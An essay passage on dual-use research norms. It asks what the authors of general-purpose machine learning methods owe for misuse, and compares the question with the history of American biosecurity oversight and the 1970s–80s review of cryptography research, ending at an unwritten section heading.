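# Dual-use research norms and general-purpose methods in machine learning

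## What dual-use research is, and what a general-purpose method is

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that other people could use to cause harm. The usual example is altering a bird influenza virus to learn how it might start a pandemic, since the findings could help vaccine makers but could also help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. In biology, cryptography, nuclear physics and computer security, people have had to decide who must foresee such harm, who reviews the work and who may stop it. These questions came up later in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and they are hard to apply to much of its research. Many of the field's papers present better ways of training models in general, not for a particular application, and the same improvement can go into both a model that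 reads medical scans and one that writes fraudulent emails.

A general-purpose method improves how developers build, train or run models, whatever the models are for. A specific harmful capability, by contrast, is an ability whose main added value is in causing one identifiable kind of harm, such as designing a more transmissible virus.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The older meaning of "dual use" comes from arms control and export law, and it separates civil uses from military ones. Under the American export rules, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), a dual-use item is one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, expressly includes software and technology, so a computer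 program can qualify. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* gives a typical example, thiodiglycol, a solvent used in cosmetics and microscopy that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Governments may control such goods without thinking the military use is wrong, because they want a say in who gets them. The same article adds that packet switching, the technique underlying the internet, began as a way for military installations to communicate during a nuclear war, so the division between military and civil uses is not a division between bad and good ones.

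The second meaning of "dual use" concerns good and bad uses. It took hold in biology after 2004, when the US National Research Council published a report on biotechnology and terrorism. Earlier policy had tried to stop materials and equipment from spreading, but the 2004 report shifted concern to scientific research itself, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. The dilemma in this sense always involves both a researcher who does the work and someone else who later uses it to cause harm. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts any unethical or malicious application as misuse, whether civilian or military.

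Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) point out that information technology is dual-use in both senses. The second sense matters more for research norms because it concerns what scientists owe to others, while export law mostly concerns what exporters may ship. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) argue that "dual-use" describes a range of possible applications and cannot also serve as a moral judgment, which depends on who uses a technology, for what and in which circumstances.

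Language technology researchers disagree about what dual use means. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, define it as the malicious reuse of things developed without harmful intent, which excludes unintended side effects such as gender bias in machine translation. van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, prefers an older, broader definition that includes every unintended consequence that harms people's lives. The choice matters a lot to anyone who improves training methods, because the broad definition would also cover lost jobs and electricity consumption, while the narrow one covers only deliberate misuse. Biology's rules on misuse took shape around dual use in this narrower sense.

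### Why "could be misused" is too wide

If dual use meant only that someone could do harm with a thing, a kitchen knife would qualify, and so would nearly everything else in a kitchen. Kitchen knives are necessary household tools, but they are used in at least half of knife crimes, according to Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They remark that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for those crimes.

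Researchers make the same complaint about their own work. When van Miltenburg asked specialists in language generation which harms their technology might cause, one of the 23 who answered called the question ridiculous and compared it to asking about "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink". Van Miltenburg replies that academics are privileged because society pays them to produce knowledge, so they should ask how their work affects society. That is a fair reason to consider the question, but it doesn't help distinguish a general-purpose tool, such as a hammer, from something more directly dangerous, such as a pathogen.

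The definition therefore has to be narrowed somewhat. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, warns that a category built on theoretical possibility would be "unmanageably large", and Patterson (2012) concedes that most research in the life sciences could conceivably fall into it. Resnik (2008), in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, observes that a wide definition creates paperwork for harmless science, while a narrow one, such as a list of dangerous microbes, misses real hazards. Resnik's example of a missed hazard is a mathematical model, produced without handling a pathogen, of how an attacker might contaminate the American milk supply. Federal health officials asked the journal not to publish it, but the editors went ahead because they judged that the paper would do more to help health agencies prevent or limit an attack. Mathematical work can therefore be hazardous, but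 the milk paper named a target and a means of attack, which a paper on training methods normally doesn't do.

Biosecurity policy defines a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The definition comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. It covers research that can reasonably be anticipated to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or a few other listed things. The version Patterson presented in 2012 is stricter, requiring a "significant threat with broad potential consequences".

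"Of concern" therefore means that the possible harm must also be direct, large in scale and foreseeable. A kitchen knife doesn't meet the scale requirement, because one attacker with a knife can hurt only so many people. The directness requirement excludes cases in which a harmful user would have to add a great deal of further work before the result hurt anyone. A better training method seems at first to be one of these cases, because nobody can use it to injure a person until someone has gathered data, paid for computation, trained a model and put the model to use.

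The boundaries of the class are still vague. Resnik asks whether "reasonably anticipated" means a 5% chance or a 10% chance, and whether a threat has to involve one death or a hundred. In July, the United States Government (2026) replaced its DURC rules with a policy that refers to outcomes experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer but still not a number. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, had already concluded that the idea of dual use had failed at its main purpose, identifying the research that needs extra scrutiny. Forge doubts that any fixed line is possible, because whether research belongs in the class depends on who is able and willing to do the harm at a given time and place.

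Grinbaum and Adomaitis nonetheless see nothing in the definition that confines it to biology, and they propose extending it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their examples of what would count include persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks. People do all of these things with a finished model. Whether the concern also applies to the procedure that produced the model is a separate question, which depends partly on what that procedure contains.

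### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts with the parameters set more or less at random and improves them by repeating a short cycle.

The model first makes predictions on some examples. An error measure L then scores the predictions with a single number, lower being better. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict each next fragment of a word. L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that in fact came next. The computer then works out the gradient, ∇L(θ), a list with one entry per parameter that gives how steeply the error would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error:

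θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, sets how large each step is. For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, and error L = (θ − 3)². If θ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the gradient is 2(θ − 3) = −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6 and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. The next gradient is −4.8, so θ moves to 1.08 and the error falls to about 3.69. Further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large model applies the same rule to billions of parameters, estimating the gradient at each step from a small batch of data.

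This rule takes a list of slopes and returns a list of adjusted parameters, and it works identically whether the slopes came from poetry, protein sequences or malicious software. The subject matter enters through the data and L.

A case from chemistry illustrates this division. Researchers took a generative model for drug discovery, whose objective steered it away from toxic molecules, and reversed the objective so that it favored toxicity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known agents. Such a reversal amounts to changing a sign in the model's scoring function, and the method that optimizes the score can stay the same.

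Biology has similar cases. Forge describes a technique for turning a bacterium that controls gypsy moths into a fine aerosol, which would work equally well on anthrax because the two bacteria are so similar. Whether the technique is harmless or deadly depends on the input. But it suits only particles of a certain size, and a reviewer could list the organisms it might be used on, whereas a training rule can be applied to anything that has a gradient.

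### What a methods paper contributes

A methods paper describes a technique and gives evidence that it beats the usual one, typically by comparing the two on the field's standard tests. These techniques apply at many different stages of training.

An optimiser is the update rule, and a paper on optimisers proposes a better one. Momentum, a classic refinement, keeps a running total of past gradients, m(t+1) = βm(t) + ∇L(θ(t)), with β a little below 1, and uses m in place of the latest gradient. This makes steps larger in directions where the gradients agree over time and smaller where they keep changing sign. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also rescales each parameter's step according to how large its recent gradients have been.

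An architecture is the general form of a model's function, and the parameters determine the specific function. The best-known example is the transformer, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. Its designers built it for translation, and other researchers have since applied it to images, speech and proteins.

Developers use post-training techniques to shape a model's behaviour after the main round of training. One common approach collects human judgements about which of two answers is better and trains the model to produce the preferred kind. The purpose comes from the judgements, even though the technique seems more tied to a particular purpose than an optimiser does. For example, if raters preferred threatening messages, the same technique would train the model to write good threats.

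Researchers seem to see work on general-purpose methods as further from harm than work on applications. Kaffee and colleagues asked language researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable the tasks they worked on were to misuse. Applications averaged 4.3 and machine learning methods 3.2. The gap is weak evidence because the survey had only 48 complete responses, spread over many areas, and 3.2 is still above the midpoint of the scale. Some respondents said that they limited misuse by choosing safe topics, and one hoped to stick to niche tasks that nobody could generalise. The inventor of an optimiser cannot take that precaution, because an optimiser is meant to work on many tasks.

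### What researchers can release

"Releasing" a piece of machine learning research can mean several different things, which leave the recipient with different amounts of work still to do.

| Released item | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | Can the releaser take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | An account of how the method works | Code, data, computation, skill | No |
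| Code | A working implementation | Data, computation, some skill | Not once others have copied it |
| Data | Examples to learn from | Training code, computation, skill | Not once others have copied it |
| Model weights | The learned parameters, so the trained model itself | Hardware to run it | Not once others have copied them |
| Running service | Answers from a model that stays with its provider | An account | Yes, the provider can refuse requests or close the service |

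People who publish an optimiser usually release both the idea and the code. The code is often short enough for a competent programmer to rewrite from the paper, so withholding it while publishing the idea would do little more than delay its use. Forge contrasts a failure to control the supply of an object, which is a failure on one occasion, with the release of knowledge of how to make a weapon, which is out for all time. Model weights have features of both, because they are expensive manufactured objects that can be copied as easily as a text file.

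Forge infers that control does more good the "higher up" the knowledge spectrum it is applied, because a hazard stopped at the research stage doesn't need to be policed later. For general methods, this advice conflicts with Forge's own warning about unmanageable categories. Knowledge higher up the spectrum has more legitimate uses, and optimisers are near the top of the spectrum for machine learning research.

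### An optimiser that saves a third

Suppose that a small university team invents an optimiser that reaches the same model quality with one third less compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A training run that used to need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP now needs 2 × 10²⁴. A developer who still uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gets the result that previously took 1.5 times as much, a factor known as the compute-equivalent gain. The optimiser saves compute only in training; a finished model of the same size takes as much compute to run as before.

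The team's paper contains the new update rule, comparisons on language and image models, and a link to the code. It does not mention viruses or fraud, and the team had no reason to think about either. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that even in the life sciences, many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their work. The team had less to alert them to misuse than a biologist, who can at least consider the risks of a particular organism.

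A hospital group then uses the method to train a diagnostic model, and a large AI company adopts it for its next general-purpose system. Another developer uses it to train a capable model and publishes the weights for anyone to download, and a criminal group adapts that model to run extortion schemes. The victims can say that without the optimiser the model would have been weaker, more expensive to train, or available later. The authors can answer that they supplied no data, objective or weights, that the developer would have trained something anyway, and that the same few lines of code benefited the hospital's patients. Both accounts could be true. What, if anything, do the authors owe to people harmed by a model trained with their method?

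## How biosecurity rules divide responsibility for dangerous research

American rules for biological research divide responsibility for foreseeing misuse among the scientist who proposes an experiment, the university that employs them, the agency that funds it and an outside panel. Most of their duties come before the experiment begins. Scientists and officials developed these rules piece by piece over fifty years, usually after a scare, beginning with concerns about laboratory accidents.

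### From accidents to misuse

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The technique was new, and they feared that a harmless bacterium might acquire a dangerous trait and escape. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, but that researchers should not yet do a few kinds of experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, and universities set up biosafety committees to apply them. The guidelines, much amended, still apply. In August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would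 cover all biohazards and loosen requirements for low-risk work.

People often cite the Asilomar conference as an example of scientists governing themselves, but its organisers deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda. That made their task easier, because the sealed rooms and filtered air that can contain an organism can't stop a published method from spreading.

The 2004 National Research Council report, which brought the second meaning of "dual use" into biology, addressed the problem that Asilomar had avoided. It is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. One of the cases behind it came from Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice altered the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that it killed even vaccinated animals. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed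 before they begin: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted few new laws. It proposed that existing biosafety committees review such experiments first and refer hard cases to a national body. Authors and journals would keep deciding what to publish. The committee also asked for a standing advisory group, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

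The board's 2007 definition of dual-use research of concern depends on what people can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding", so a researcher is responsible for what a competent person could have expected at the time. By that standard, the mousepox team had nothing to declare until the results came in. The board also proposed that the principal investigator, the senior scientist in charge of a project, make the first assessment, because that person knows the work best. An obvious weakness is that the investigator also wants the grant. American policy has still returned to this arrangement repeatedly, each time adding more people to check the investigator's assessment.

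### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could start spreading between people, and which changes health agencies should look for in wild strains. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

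The decision to publish belonged to the two journals. The work was unclassified, and American officials had no ready legal power to block it, so they asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It had never before advised holding back part of a paper. Its members thought the harm from misuse could be exceptionally large and that this outweighed the benefits of printing everything.

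The advice depended on a way to get the missing details to the vaccine researchers and health officials who needed them. Nobody found a workable one, partly because of export and freedom-of-information law. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, a group of mostly flu specialists concluded that partial publication was impractical and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

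The board met again at the end of March to review revised manuscripts and further evidence, some of it classified. All 18 voting members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 supported publishing Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get out of a difficult situation and had not weighed the risks and benefits properly. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

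The Dutch government instead told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology under European Union rules and needed a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and the university hospital that employed him challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a district court sided with the government, holding that the exemptions for basic research and for information already in the public domain did not cover the manuscript. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

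The only binding control over either paper came from a law written mainly to regulate trade in sensitive goods and industrial know-how. Oddly, because the law exempted public information, an author might need a licence to send an unpublished manuscript abroad, but not once a journal had printed it. The law also left the Dutch export office to judge virology, since the American board, which had the expertise, had no binding power.

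Both sets of reviewers also came late. NIH helped fund both projects, but the question of misuse reached a national body only after the papers were written, and by then Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference. Reviewers could still delay or trim the papers, but it was too late to change the experiments.

### Lists of agents, 2012 to 2024

The US government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting to reconsider the two papers. Later policies moved the review earlier in a project and changed who carried it out.

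| Policy | What brought a project under review | Who looked first | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, plus one of seven listed effects | Funding agencies, going through their own projects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same two lists | The investigator, then a university committee | The university and the funding agency together |
| 2017 | An expected enhancement of a pathogen able to cause a pandemic | The funding agency | The funding agency, advised by a department-level panel |
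| 2024 (displaced a day before it was due to start) | A longer list of agents plus listed effects, or an expected gain in pandemic potential | The investigator, then a university committee | The funding agency, with department-level review for the more dangerous category |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes is likely enough and the consequences could be serious | The investigator, then a university committee | The funding agency, after a single outside body's recommendation; the most dangerous work gets no federal money |

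A list of agents has the great advantage that a researcher can check it without predicting anything, but the next surprise may involve an agent that isn't on it. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012, so the Australian experiment would not have required review under that list even if the researchers had foreseen the result.

The 2017 policy had a narrower purpose and, instead of using the list, covered projects that would enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It ended a pause, in force since October 2014, on federal funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, a new panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unmodified. The funding agencies chose which projects to send to the panel, and an agency that already likes a proposal has some reason to decide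 that it needs no extra review. Reason complains that the 2024 policy clarified which experiments deserved extra scrutiny but left the same agencies to decide which ones qualified.

The 2024 policy combined the separate rules on dual-use research of concern and on enhanced pathogens in one document, with two categories of research. It also widened the range of agents and experiments that universities had to examine. COGR, an association of research institutions, and the American Biological Safety Association took questions about this change to NIH. Universities had prepared to begin following the policy on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

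The order also told agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for this research and told grant holders to check their own projects for work that might qualify. The new policy was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, but it is dated 20 July 2026.

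### What the 2026 policy forbids

A July 2026 U.S. government policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, wherever it takes place. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents this as the first explicit ban. The policy also ends funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Other foreign projects must meet U.S. oversight standards. The ban does not cover most purely computational work.

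An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it passes two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
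- changing the species or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that has been extinct or eradicated

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". One example is a surge of hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Another is trade losses in an important farm commodity, a much lower threshold.

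The seven outcomes are close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and most of them go back to the Fink report. The other half of the trigger changed in 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach centred on the potential consequences of research. After checking a list, a microbiologist who works on an obscure pathogen now also has to estimate what the experiment might produce and how bad that would be.

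The policy sets two thresholds for how likely an outcome must be. Research with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes gets no money. Research that only has the potential for one may go ahead after outside review. That potential must meet a "non-trivial likelihood" standard, under which experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen, but one that is technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy does not define "substantial" or quantify either threshold, although the difference between them determines whether a project is reviewed or denied funding.

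Scientists quickly objected to this. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules expect the vague wording to complicate decisions about what the government will fund. One of them is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), he expects so much uncertainty in practice that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. That seems right, because a nervous official could use the same wording to stop a great deal of ordinary microbiology, while a relaxed one could stop very little.

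The policy is also vague about benefits. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that gain-of-function experiments can help scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that restricting carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products, and a footnote to the definition calls for weighing such benefits against the possible harm. But the ban itself has no exception for useful research. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit can keep an experiment from being classed as forbidden, or only counts in favor of research that was never forbidden.

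The answer would decide a case like the bird flu papers. Both teams set out to change how a virus spreads, which is on the list, and the work could have led to a pandemic. On an ordinary reading of the new policy, the United States would now refuse to fund either project. The benefit to surveillance was one of the main reasons for publishing the results in 2012, but the policy does not make clear how much that benefit would count before the work began.

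### One proposal, from attestation to audit

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants federal money to study how a pig virus changes in vaccinated herds, in order to keep the vaccine up to date. The study could produce a strain that the vaccine no longer stops, which is one of the seven outcomes.

The virologist must decide before applying whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and must attest to the answer in writing. The NSABB proposed this self-assessment in 2007, without the written attestation. The virologist must consider biological, physical, technological and informational risks, as well as "epistemic" risks, which the policy does not define.

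If the answer is "possibly", the virologist takes the project to the university's institutional review entity. This committee needs at least five members who know enough life science to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add local residents. The committee and the virologist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A separate official, the institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function research, then certifies under penalty of law that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the virologist's answer is correct.

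The application now goes to the funding agency. If the agency is interested, its staff check the attestation themselves and look for risks that the university missed. They ask for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which might involve changing the experiment, limiting access to the laboratory or giving a journal early notice. The drafting is muddled here, because the definition of a mitigation plan excludes plans for allowing potentially dangerous research, while the policy elsewhere permits such research after review.

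The agency sends everything to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members must cover fields from molecular biology and veterinary countermeasures to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The panel should answer within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in a declared emergency or for a project critical to national security. It advises the agency, which makes the decision. Unlike the 2017 panel, it also receives investigators' attestations that no such risk exists, at least for projects that might be funded.

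Negative attestations matter most, because a dishonest or careless investigator will answer "no" to avoid the longer process. The review body may audit up to 25% of them each year, chosen at random, but it need not audit any. At the full rate, a single wrong answer has a 75% chance of escaping audit, and an investigator who files one every year for five years has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being audited at least once. Funding agencies also read the attestations, so the real odds of detection may be higher.

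Suppose the virologist wins the grant. The university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following its mitigation plan. If the risk grows, the work should stop while the virologist consults the university and the agency. If at any point the research may meet the definition of the banned class, the virologist must halt it immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This duty would have applied to the mousepox team, whose problem was an unexpected result.

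An investigator or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The university can also be held responsible for an employee's violation. Award contracts must treat compliance as material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain its money by deception. The five-year penalty applies both to false attestations and to failure to recognise and report research that has unexpectedly come under the rules, so a scientist who hid nothing can still be punished for missing the change.

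In an opinion article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that researchers, institutions and funders will all be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. When several parties share a duty, each may assume that another has done it, so the policy gives each of them a separate document to produce or check. It is less successful at separating their interests, because the investigator, the university and often the agency all want the project to go ahead. The review body is the first participant with no obvious stake in the project.

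The penalties will also lead cautious, honest investigators to declare too much or choose another subject, because declaring a harmless project delays it by a few months, while failing to declare a dangerous one may lose them five years of funding. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes that the policy will chill all research on infectious disease, as 虎嗅网 also reports. The suspensions so far give some support to this fear. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also halted some work on antibodies.

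### Deadlines and the suspended projects

Many of the bodies and procedures that the virologist would need may not exist yet. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to universities. Universities have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to form their committees and appoint their contacts.

There is no public sign that agencies met either of the first two deadlines. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list with entries up to 16 November, still listed the NIH guidance as something to watch for on the day before it was due. Agencies do not seem to have announced the guidance or the review body by early December. A missed deadline is likely but not certain, because an agency can appoint a panel without publicising it. The policy is also inconsistent about the guidance. One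 passage sets the 120-day limit, and another gives department heads 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project paused until NIH has issued its requirements and the review body exists. Some projects have waited well over a year for a decision on whether they are dangerous. When a rule gives reviewers a deadline but no consequence for missing it, only the researchers suffer from the delay.

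### Work that the money does not reach

All these duties depend on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no general law with enforceable penalties on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. A company that takes no government money and uses no listed agent can therefore do experiments for which a professor would lose funding.

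The 2026 policy narrows this gap a little. A university that receives any federal life sciences money must look for risky work among its privately funded projects and report it once a year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money or contracts. Going further would take legislation. The GAO, Congress's audit office, describes March 2025 bills that would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. The board would address Reason's complaint that funders judge their own projects, but it would still control only federal money. The rules on ordering synthetic DNA have the same limit, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, which urges Congress to extend screening to everyone else.

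The World Health Organization could not withhold grants or license anyone, so its 2022 guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences instead set out tasks for everyone involved in research. Governments should assess risks, pass suitable laws and cooperate across borders. Funders should consider possible misuse when they choose projects, and publishers should decide in advance how to handle manuscripts that raise concerns. Scientists, universities and companies also have tasks, regardless of who funds the work.

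The 2022 framework covers the people whom American policy leaves out, but only as advice. A state or journal that ignores it faces no penalty, and a duty spread so widely is easy to leave to someone else. The framework and American policy differ most clearly on publishers, who made the final decision on the bird flu papers. The framework treats publishers as part of the oversight system. Under the American policy of 2026, editors "could consider" a stricter review for manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and authors need to describe their precautions only if the journal asks.

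## How cryptography, nuclear physics, chemistry and computer security handle hazardous knowledge

American biosecurity rules rely mostly on the threat of losing funding, because a laboratory that loses its grant usually has to stop. But a mathematician can do hazardous work without a grant, and a software flaw becomes dangerous as soon as someone who would exploit it reads about it. Other fields have therefore tried different triggers (the feature that brings work under a rule) and different duty-holders (the people who must then act). A trigger can be an object, such as a listed pathogen or a type of document. It can also be a purpose, such as making a weapon, or an expected outcome, such as a virus that spreads more easily.

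Of these fields, cryptography is the most similar to research on training methods. Its results are general mathematics, and the same cipher can protect a bank, a dissident or a foreign army.

### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign communications and protects American ones, so it wants Americans to have strong ciphers and other countries to have weak ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency considered the technique classified, although it accepted that the pair had used no classified material. Cryptographers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already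 found the underlying idea and called it "non-secret encryption", according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Their secrecy had delayed the open discovery by a few years at most.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, warning that such work might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

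Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay the fine or go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented two students' papers while the students stood beside him on stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

The Patent Office had a stronger power, to order secrecy. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office set no end date, gave no reasons and mentioned no appeal. Officials withdrew the order that June after public protests.

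In 1977 the National Science Foundation also agreed to send the NSA grant applications for cryptography research, while keeping the final decision. The NSA approved a proposal from Ron Rivest at MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a cipher that later protected much of the internet's traffic. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers were experts with strong reasons to look for threats, but they did not foresee that the proposal would contribute to one of the most important results in the field.

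In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to grant proposals from Rivest and his RSA co-inventor Leonard Adleman, arguing that publishing the likely results would harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded Adleman anyway, on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and withhold it for up to sixty days while the government decided whether to classify it. This made the researcher responsible for recognising the hazard, much as biosecurity policy later did.

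### Voluntary review

Inman first wanted a law restricting cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The members, none of whom had sought a security clearance for the work, rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

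In 1981 the group proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would return papers promptly and, as far as possible, explain any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could turn to a five-member panel, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The process would be voluntary for both authors and journals.

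About 46 papers had gone through review by 1982. The NSA raised concerns about two, and everyone accepted the solution in both cases. Review therefore seems to have done little damage to research, but its effect on security is less clear, because an author with a sensitive result could choose not to submit it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Davida, a member of the study group, argued in a dissent that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

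Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and could judge the papers. Machine learning has far more papers, and no agency understands as well what each could be used for.

Researchers used the system for about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied, and the law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged it a failure and called for legislation. The damage was smaller than the NSA had feared because people outside government were slow to adopt strong ciphers. Inman later said that, if he had to decide again, he would be interested in how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect companies as well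 as the government. Hellman had foreseen that need, but he was not proud of how he had decided to fight the NSA. He admitted he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, although he would still have done most of what he did.

### A secret method for breaking ciphers

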